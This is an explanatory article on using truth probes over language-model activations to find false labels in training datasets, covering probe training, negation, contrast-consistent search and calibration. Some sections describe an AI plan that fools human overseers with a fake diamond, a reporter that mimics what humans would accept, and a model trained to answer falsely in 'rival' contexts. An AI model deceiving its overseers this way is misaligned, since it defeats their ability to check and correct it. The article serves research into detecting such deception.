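# Using truth probes to find false labels in training data

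## What does it mean to check a training label with a truth probe?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement and turns them into a score for how true the statement is. Researchers mostly use these probes to study what models have learned about the world, but the probes can also help clean training data. Developers train language models on large collections of questions and answers, and some of the answers are wrong. If a model has already learned a good deal about the subject, the numbers it computes may indicate the error. Developers can therefore run a probe over the collection and recheck the answers that score low.

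A label is the answer that a dataset attaches to a question, or the true/false mark it attaches to a statement. Training a model on a label adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives that label a higher probability next time. The adjustment works the same way whether the label is right or wrong.

### Where false labels come from

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes several ordinary ways that training leads a model to output false statements. A model trained to imitate human writing picks up common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for holding people's attention may learn to produce compelling falsehoods, and one rewarded for pleasing human raters may learn errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues doubt that making models larger will remove these problems, because they come from the training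 objective and have little to do with the model's ability.

The raters in that last example are weak supervisors, meaning people or smaller models that supply labels but are less reliable than the model learning from them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, tested what happens when a model learns from such labels. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then used its predictions on new questions, including the mistakes, as labels for a much larger model. The larger models consistently did better than their supervisors, even though the training rewarded them for copying the supervisors' mistakes, but they did worse than models trained on correct labels. So a capable model can draw on its own knowledge when it learns from a bad dataset, but the false labels still make it less accurate.

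A weak supervisor also makes these errors on particular kinds of question, and a second annotator with the same training and blind spots will probably make them too. A check from a different source can therefore help, even if it is imperfect. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a method for reading a model's knowledge can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the human annotators, as long as it makes different mistakes.

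### What a probe reads

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes the vectors through many layers. At each layer, the model updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it, then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. For the fragment "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), "Louisiana" should be among the most probable. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. Each usually contains thousands of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the model can record them all.

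Those numbers may contain information about truth, even though training rewards a model for predicting text. Keeping track of which sentences are true may help the model predict. Some sceptics argue that a system built to predict sequences cannot know anything, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it does the job. Evolution selected human beings for reproductive fitness, and they became able to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model tracks truth.

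The usual truth probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d the weights and b the constant. Suppose the vector had only three entries, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the weights were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 with a constant of −0.3. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.2. Many probes then convert the sum, z, to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives about 0.77 here. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies this statement as true. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, the truth direction, along which the probe separates true statements from false ones. Researchers can fit the weights to statements whose truth they already know. They can also fit them without such statements, as in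 contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe that gives confident and opposite scores to the two possible answers to a question.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't determine a threshold. As Mallen and colleagues note about a related detector, anyone using the scores has to set one, and the right choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

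### The check, step by step

1. Write each question out together with its label, so that the two make a claim. "Are cats mammals?" with the label "Yes" becomes a text asserting that cats are mammals.
2. Run the text through the model. The model does not have to generate anything. In the simplest arrangement this is the base checkpoint, the copy of the model saved before any training on the labels under examination.
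3. Record the activations at one chosen layer.
4. Apply the probe to get a score.
5. Flag every label whose score falls below the threshold.
6. Send the flagged labels to a reviewer who has better information than the original annotator had, such as a reference work or more time.

The third step requires choosing a layer and a position in the text. Mallen and colleagues found that early layers carry little signal and that probes on middle layers tend to generalize better to new conditions than probes on late ones. For the position, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows common practice and takes the activations at the final token of a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that the signal may not persist to the end of the sentence, and they prefer a probe that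 searches for the informative tokens.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose first that the dataset asks whether Paris is in France and the label is "Yes". This fact appears many times in the text the model was trained on, so the probe gives the label a high score and the label passes. Most labels in a decent dataset should pass like this.

Checking labels with a truth probe is meant to catch mistakes such as an annotator marking "Can penguins fly?" with "Yes". The model was trained on a lot of text about penguins, so the probe gives the label a low score, and the reviewer corrects it.

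The check can miss a false label that repeats a popular myth. Suppose the question "Do people use only a tenth of their brains?" has the label "Yes". A model that learned this myth from its training text will give the claim a high score, so the check won't flag the label. Such misses are unlikely to be rare, because a misconception common among annotators is probably also common in the model's training text. The check is therefore weakest on the errors that annotators share most widely.

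A probe can also flag a true label. If a dataset correctly names the mayor of a town who took office last month, and the model's training text ends a year earlier, the model may still represent the predecessor as mayor, and the correct label will score low. A true label can also be flagged because the model has learned nothing about the subject. For example, one of the true statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use is that the city of Mâcon is in France, and a small model may have learned nothing about Mâcon. A probe with only two verdicts, true and false, has no verdict for such a claim, so its flag on an obscure claim may reflect only a gap in what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested ordinary two-way probes on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found that the probes often classed them as true or false with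 high confidence. Their own probe adds a third verdict, "neither", and across 16 models they found a signal for it distinct from those for true and false.

The probe measures disagreement between the label and the model, which indicates a false label only where the model is right. The probe can also misread the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad observe that a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate true from false in that region of the activations, and nobody can tell which without calibration. A reviewer should treat a flag as a reason to look up the answer. How often the look-up finds a false label depends partly on how rare false labels are in the dataset.

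### What "the model believes" means

Writers on probes freely describe models as believing statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for instance, describes a truthfulness probe as a way to tell whether a model believes a statement it has not seen before. Here, "believes" means that the model has an internal state that tracks whether such statements are true, and that it uses this state to work out what to output.

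Both conditions come from Herrmann and Levinstein, who call them accuracy and use. Accuracy means that the state should mostly match the facts on subjects the model ought to know. Use means that the state should play a part in what the model goes on to do. Use is harder to establish, because a probe can pick up information in the activations that the model doesn't use. A high AUROC is evidence of accuracy but does not establish use. Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the state be coherent across negations and rephrasings, and that one way of decoding it work across subjects. They treat all four requirements as matters of degree.

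Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this controversial because belief is usually understood as a mental state. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, under a wide range of theories, agents built on language models would have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the important objection that carrying information about the world is different from believing something about it.

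### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, strongly influenced work on reading a model's knowledge from its internals as a safeguard against outputs that people cannot check. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People approve the plans whose predicted footage seems to end well, so they would approve a plan that replaced the diamond with a convincing fake. But the predictor probably could not forecast the footage correctly unless its computation represented the swap somewhere. The report's central problem is how to extract that knowledge from the predictor.

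The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train it on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it still answers truthfully on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues explain that it might not, because this training could produce either a "direct translator", which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as the answer. The two give the same answers on the easy cases, so the training data cannot show which one has emerged. If the people make systematic mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the translator does not. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment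 Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A truth probe trained on labelled statements is a very simple reporter, so the same worry applies to it. A probe that had learned to estimate what an annotator would accept would still catch labels entered by mistake, but it would give high scores to false labels that annotators wrote in good faith, which a second annotator would also miss. The 2021 report's appendix on data errors suggests a similar check, which is to find the few training examples that push the reporter towards simulating humans, then discard them or label them with more care. The aim there was to clean the labels in order to get an honest reporter, whereas checking labels with a probe means using the reporter to clean the labels. A probe fitted to labels from the same annotators may inherit the errors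 it is supposed to find.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an agent that accurately reports its beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not cover probes, because they work from activations, but the ambiguity remains. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that a probe fitted only where the true answer and the prescribed answer coincide cannot tell the two apart, even though a linear probe can still recover the truth from the activations. Separating them requires some statements for which the true answer is known and differs from the annotators' likely answer.

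## How is a truth probe trained from labelled statements, and how far does it carry over?

Researchers mostly use one of two methods to fit a truth probe to statements known to be true or false. The methods differ in how they set the probe's weights.

### Two recipes

Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible. Let yᵢ be 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false, and let pᵢ be the probe's score for it after the sigmoid. The training procedure minimizes the loss

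L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

A true statement that the probe scores at 0.77 adds −log 0.77, or about 0.26, to the loss, but it would add about 2.30 if the probe scored it at 0.1. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the total loss stops falling.

The other recipe needs no search. It takes the average activation vector of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average of the false ones, μ⁻:

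w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend this difference of means because logistic regression can find a direction other than the one along which the model represents truth. As an invented example, suppose that being true moves a statement's two activations by (4, 0) and being false moves them by (−4, 0), while sounding plausible moves them by (3, 3) and sounding implausible by (−3, −3).

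| Statement | True? | Sounds plausible? | Activations | Difference-of-means score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | (7, 3) | 56 | 4 |
| Reno is west of Los Angeles. | yes | no | (1, −3) | 8 | 4 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | no | yes | (−1, 3) | −8 | −4 |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | (−7, −3) | −56 | −4 |

The true statements average (4, 0) and the false ones (−4, 0), so the difference of means is (8, 0), and the score is eight times the first activation. Logistic regression, if it runs long enough, converges on the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Here that is (1, −1), the first activation minus the second. Plausibility shifts both activations equally, so subtracting cancels its effect, which helps as long as new statements resemble the old ones. But this probe also uses the second activation,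 which on its own has nothing to do with truth. If a new kind of text raised that activation by 6 for some other reason, logistic regression would score "Paris is in France" at −2 and classify it as false, while the difference-of-means score would stay at 56.

Marks and Tegmark change the direction of the difference of means when new statements come from the same source as the training statements. They multiply it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together within each group. They prove that the result matches the direction from logistic regression when both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance.

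### Choosing the layer and the token

Marks and Tegmark used an experiment called patching to choose where to probe. They gave Llama 2 13B, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the second run into the first, one token and one layer at a time. If copying a single activation vector pushes the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE, the answer depends on that vector.

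Three groups of vectors had this effect. One was over the city's name, another was over the end of the statement and its full stop, and the third was over the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark probed the second group because those vectors seemed to summarize the whole claim. They preferred the full stop to the last word because the vector over the last word sometimes mainly reflected which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

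Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, picked the layer with less computation. At each layer, they divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within each group, then chose the layer with the highest ratio, which was layer 12 in Llama 3 8B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* applied the same ratio to nine tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks. Probes on simple geography worked from the early layers, while probes on arithmetic worked only much later in the model. A dataset that mixes kinds of question may therefore have no single best layer.

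### The first tests

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by replacing a subject's property with that of another subject, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small neural network, so the boundary it learned between true and false statements could be curved. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

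On OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, the best of the five layers tested gave an average accuracy of 71%, where guessing gives 50%. The probe reached 81% on statements about cities but only 61% on those about animals. The average rose to 83% on Llama 2 7B. The same classifier reached only 54% on vectors from BERT, an earlier language model, which suggests that the wording alone reveals little about whether a sentence is true. But Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that the probe failed on the same statements with "not" inserted.

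Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements and a harder test of transfer. They trained linear probes on one type of statement and tested them on others, in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy, even though the two sets share almost no vocabulary. Transfer was weaker in the smallest model.

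Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a probe might only measure how probable the text is. Negation can make a false statement more probable than a true one. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability correlated at 0.85 across city statements, but at −0.63 across the negated versions. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, so a truth probe that succeeds on those datasets must be using something besides probability.

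Finally, they added the truth direction to the activations of false statements to see whether the model would then call them true. They scored the effect from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In Llama 2 13B, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression on the same statements scored 0.33, although the two probes were about equally accurate as classifiers. These results favour the difference of means and are evidence that the model uses the direction, which is the condition that Herrmann and Levinstein found hard to establish.

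However, all of these statements are uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The results therefore do not show how such a probe would score a popular myth.

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by finding a second direction. They model the activations of a statement as

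h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

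Under this formula, true and false affirmative statements differ on average by 2(t_G + t_P), and true and false negated statements by 2(t_G − t_P). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the first difference as its weights. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is the dot product of the two differences, 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). The probe carries over to negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if the lengths are equal, and swaps the true and false labels if t_P is longer.

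Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions. Bürger and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 for t_G across both kinds. Their probe, which uses t_G and adjusts for polarity, was 94% accurate on topics it had not seen, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mix did equally well at 95%. The methods differed more on a less familiar test, in which Llama 3 8B played characters such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. On 104 clear-cut replies, the polarity-adjusted probe was 94% accurate, the difference of means 91% and logistic regression 79%.

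How far a probe carries over also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. Counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a low threshold, the probes carried over on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the most capable model in the study. In a control that gave the 8B model random weights, AUROCs on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the truth direction.

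In April 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* traced the two directions through Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. Probes trained there on affirmative statements classified negated ones almost perfectly backwards, as the formula predicts. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each direction accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the probes carried over to negated statements. The two directions therefore seem to describe a stage in the model's processing, and a probe fitted at too early a layer can score almost perfectly on its training topic but get the negated statements backwards.

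### From statements to questions

Most labels worth checking belong to questions, which are harder and more varied than simple statements like "Paris is in France". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether probes trained on simple statements also work on questions in Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, these probes generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself.

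The researchers also had the model answer trivia questions, 20 times each, and kept the answers that a probe scored above 0.5. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The researchers kept 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. By these figures, about four in five of the rejected answers were wrong, but the probe rejected only about 35% of the wrong answers. Nearly half of all the answers were wrong, so the same probe's rejections would be right less often in a dataset with fewer errors.

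Probes lose less performance when the wording changes than when the dataset changes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes on medical questions lost about 0.03 AUROC across specialties and about 0.10 across registers, such as exam prose and lay language. Their losses across collections of questions were uneven. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a much steeper drop in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, where a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, was 82% accurate on held-out questions from that set and 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets instead raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%.

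Questions that require computation are harder still. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements, although the geography was equally familiar. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations stayed below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

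The same study found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. A probe should therefore be applied to text in the format it was trained on.

### A third verdict

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a third verdict, "neither", alongside true and false. The verdict depends on how much support a statement has from what the model has learned. A statement is true for the model if its support passes a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short.

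Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three linear probes, each separating one class from the other two, and combined their scores into three probabilities. They then used conformal prediction to turn the probabilities into a set of possible verdicts. For statements like those used for calibration, the set contains the right verdict at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contains two verdicts, the scores were not enough to choose between them.

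Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that their probes for true and false statements point in largely independent directions, rather than the opposite directions expected if true and false were two ends of one line. The pair spanned 1.93 independent directions on average, where opposites would span close to 1 and the maximum is 2. Adding their "true" direction to the activations also changed the models' outputs more than adding the difference of means did, with an effect size of 0.44 compared with 0.16.

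However, the training examples for "neither" used invented names, and a real but obscure town may not produce the same activations as an invented one.

### Training a probe on the labels it should check

The easiest way to train the probe is to use the suspect dataset's own labels. This is circular, because the probe is trained on the same labels it is meant to check. How much harm this does depends on the kind of errors the labels contain.

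Suppose first that the errors are random, so that they depend on nothing except whether the statement is true. If a share α of the statements labelled true are false, and a share β of those labelled false are true, the difference of means becomes

(1 − α − β)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

If 20% of the labels on each side are wrong, the (8, 0) from the earlier example shrinks to (4.8, 0). The direction stays the same, so the probe still ranks the statements correctly and can be used to find errors in its own training labels. But the signal is weaker, and chance variation in the sample does not shrink with it, so estimating the direction equally well takes nearly three times as many statements.

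If the developer uses logistic regression, they should also split the dataset, train the probe on one part and score only the other. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations at each layer, and with fewer statements than that, logistic regression can almost always find weights that reproduce every label, including the wrong ones.

Systematic labelling errors change the direction the probe learns. Suppose the annotators, like many people, mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. The statements labelled true now average (7/3, 1), and the only one still labelled false is at (−7, −3). The difference is (28/3, 4), which points the same way as (7, 3), so the probe now gives plausible statements higher scores. With weights (7, 3), the Sydney statement scores 2 and the true statement about Reno scores −2. The threshold halfway between the two averages is about −19, so the probe does not flag the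 Sydney label. Splitting the dataset does not help, because each part contains the same kind of mistake, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports the closest experiment to this, using a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained to answer truthfully in "ally" contexts and falsely in "rival" ones. A probe trained only on ally contexts, where the true and prescribed answers coincide, had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival contexts, so it followed the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on both contexts scored 1.000 on the same activations, though they also had more labelled examples. The experiment did not corrupt any labels, so it does not measure what share of systematic errors a probe can tolerate.

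### Small verified sets and easy statements

One way to avoid this circularity is to have better-informed reviewers label a small sample and train the probe only on that. The sample can be small if it is varied. Liu and colleagues needed an average of only about ten examples from each of their datasets, a few hundred in all, and found that adding datasets helped more than adding examples. But a random sample may contain too few items that the annotators got wrong. If 2% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a random sample of 400 items will include about eight mislabelled ones, and on the other 392 the truth and the annotators' answers coincide, as they do in the ally contexts. So the reviewers should seek out questions that annotators are likely to get wrong.

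The alternative is to train the probe on easy statements that nobody disputes, such as the locations of large cities, and then apply it to the hard ones. Labels for easy statements are easy to get and contain few errors. The MMLU result suggests that this can work when the hard questions mainly require recall. The counting and arithmetic results suggest that it often fails when they require several steps. The probe may also have learned common belief rather than truth, since the two match on easy statements.

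A developer can combine the two approaches by training the probe on easy statements, including negated ones, and keeping the verified items to set the threshold and test the probe on known misconceptions. If the probe scores most of those misconceptions as true, a high score elsewhere in the dataset is little evidence that a label is free of the annotators' shared mistakes.

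## How does contrast-consistent search find a truth direction without labels?

A probe trained on a dataset's labels can learn the annotators' mistakes along with the truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by training the probe without labels. If a yes-or-no question has a clear answer, exactly one of "yes" and "no" is right, so CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two answers get opposite scores.

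### Contrast pairs

The developer writes each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair. The developer runs both through the model and records the activations at the last token of each. The answers can be other words, such as "positive" and "negative", which Burns and colleagues used for film reviews.

Contrast-consistent search needs pairs in which exactly one half is true, and these are harder to build when a question has more than two possible answers. For a set of news articles, Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one. A developer checking labels doesn't know the correct answer, so they can't be sure that either half is true. If the dataset gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and the developer pairs it with "Melbourne", both halves are false. Turning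 the label into a yes-or-no question, "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", is safer because exactly one of the two answers is right whether or not the label is correct.

### Subtracting the mean of each half

The two texts in a pair differ in both their last word and their truth, and the last word can affect the activations much more. Suppose, for example, that the first of two activations is 5 when a text ends in "Yes" and −5 when it ends in "No", while the second is 1 when the text is true and −1 when it is false.

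| Text | Activations | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Can penguins fly? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Can penguins fly? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

A probe that used only the first activation would give opposite scores to the halves of every pair, but it would only detect the last word. CCS prevents this by averaging the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracting that average from each of them, then doing the same for the "No" texts. Here the averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and subtracting them leaves only the difference in truth.

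This works best when "yes" is the right answer to about half the questions. If it were right for nine in ten, the average of the "Yes" texts would be (5, 0.8), because most of those texts would be true. Subtracting that average would leave a true "Yes" text at only 0.2 on the second activation and a false one at −1.8. The signs would still be correct, but a little noise could make the 0.2 negative. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to avoid this. A developer checking a dataset can use its existing labels to balance it, which is close enough if most of those labels are right.

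### The two losses

CCS then trains a linear probe with a sigmoid, like those described earlier. Let p⁺ be the probe's score for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its score for the "No" text. If the scores are to behave like probabilities of being true, they should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalizes pairs that don't:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

The confidence loss is the square of the smaller score, so it is low when the probe clearly rejects at least one of the two answers:

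L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Training minimizes the sum of the consistency and confidence losses, averaged over all pairs. Suppose the probe scores "Are cats mammals? Yes" at 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" at 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
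| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe can minimize either loss alone without distinguishing between the answers. Scoring every text 0.5 makes the consistency loss zero, and scoring every text 0 makes the confidence loss zero. The sum of the two losses is zero only when one answer scores 1 and the other 0.

A minor flaw of the confidence loss is that it falls only when a score approaches 0. Scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give a confidence loss of 0.01, while scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.64, although the two pairs are equally inconsistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this with a symmetric version, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

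Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each loss contributes by removing one at a time. They used Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS worked well. With only the confidence loss, average accuracy on each dataset stayed between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency loss, it fell to between 60% and 70%. Changing the training to rule out the solution in which every score is exactly 0.5 did not fix this. The averages then ranged from 58% to 77%.

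Their explanation is that activations hardly vary along some directions. Every text scores close to 0.5 along such a direction, so the scores in each pair add up to about 1, even if the direction is unrelated to truth. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions where the activations vary a lot. The probe's scores didn't all collapse to 0 in this experiment because the probe had no constant term. After the mean subtraction, the weighted sums in each half average zero, so they cannot all be negative. Burns and colleagues included a constant, so their probe needs the consistency loss to stop the constant from pushing every score towards 0.

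### From a score to a flag

Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the probability that the answer is "yes", so CCS averages them:

p(yes) = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For the cat question this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. If the dataset's label is "Yes", the label scores 0.85 and passes. If the label is "No", it scores 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the developer flags it.

The 0.15 does not mean that the label has a 15% chance of being right. Burns and colleagues leave calibrating the probabilities to future work. The average, taken over the "yes" score and one minus the "no" score, also hides disagreement between the two. Scores of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" give 0.55, and so do scores of 0.9 and 0.8, but in the second case the probe has rated both answers as probably true. A developer can catch such cases by recording the consistency loss with each score, which is 0.01 for the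 first pair and 0.49 for the second. A high loss may mean that the question is badly worded or has no clear answer.

### Which end of the direction is "true"?

Nothing in the training guarantees that high scores mean "true", as the example has assumed so far. If the developer multiplies all the weights and the constant by −1, every score p becomes 1 − p. The scores for the cat question change from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss and the symmetric confidence loss both stay at 0.01, but the averaged "yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15, so the false label "No" now passes and the correct label "Yes" gets a flag. A developer who takes high scores to mean "true" when they mean "false" reverses the flags across the whole dataset, so the labels that need checking pass.

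Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". They calculated the accuracy both ways round and reported the higher figure. Mallen and colleagues made the choice with a separate set of labelled examples. Both methods use the labels for only one yes-or-no decision, but reporting the higher figure inflates the accuracy of weak probes, because the result can't fall below 50%. Coin flips would average about 52% on 400 questions if the tester could reverse them all whenever that helped. Probes with random weights can do better than coin flips, because truth may affect many activations at once. Mallen and colleagues cite earlier work in which some random probes reached a high AUROC with no training beyond this choice of end. The accuracy of random probes is therefore a fairer baseline for CCS than 50%.

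Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to tell, without labels, which end of the probe's direction means "true". If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should make a false statement and joining them with "or" should make a true one. The end where the "and" statements fall is the false end. Burns and colleagues say this should work in principle. It requires the model to represent the truth of compound statements as well as simple ones.

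### Using the dataset's own labels to choose the end

Someone checking a dataset already has labels, most of which are probably right. The simplest way to decide which end of the direction means "true" is to choose the one that matches most of those labels.

To see when this works, suppose the probe is the right way round and gets a share e_p of the questions wrong, while a share e_l of the labels is false. The probe and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, so that the probe is no more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong, they agree on a share

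a = (1 − e_p)(1 − e_l) + e_p e_l = 1 − e_p − e_l + 2 e_p e_l

Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, use this formula to estimate the accuracy of classifiers of brain signals. Subtracting one half and factorizing gives

a − ½ = 2 (½ − e_p)(½ − e_l)

If the probe and the labels are each right more than half the time, both brackets are positive and the agreement exceeds 50%. Reversing the probe changes the agreement from a to 1 − a, which is below 50%, so the rule chooses the correct end. If most of the labels were false, the rule would choose the wrong end. The developer should therefore apply the rule to the whole dataset, not to a part where annotators may be mostly wrong, such as a collection of popular myths.

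If a probe is 71.2% accurate and the labels are 90% correct, the two agree on about 67% of questions when the probe's output is read correctly and 33% when true and false are reversed. With 1,000 questions, chance is very unlikely to make the reversed reading agree more often. A probe with 54% accuracy would agree with the same labels on only 53.2% of questions, and with 300 questions we would choose the wrong reading about one time in eight.

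The rule can also work when the errors are not independent. Even if the probe and the labels were never wrong on the same question, they would agree on a share 1 − e_p − e_l of the questions, which is 61% in the example with the stronger probe. If they tend to be wrong on the same questions, they agree more often than the formula for independent errors predicts, which makes the correct end easier to identify, but the check misses the errors they share.

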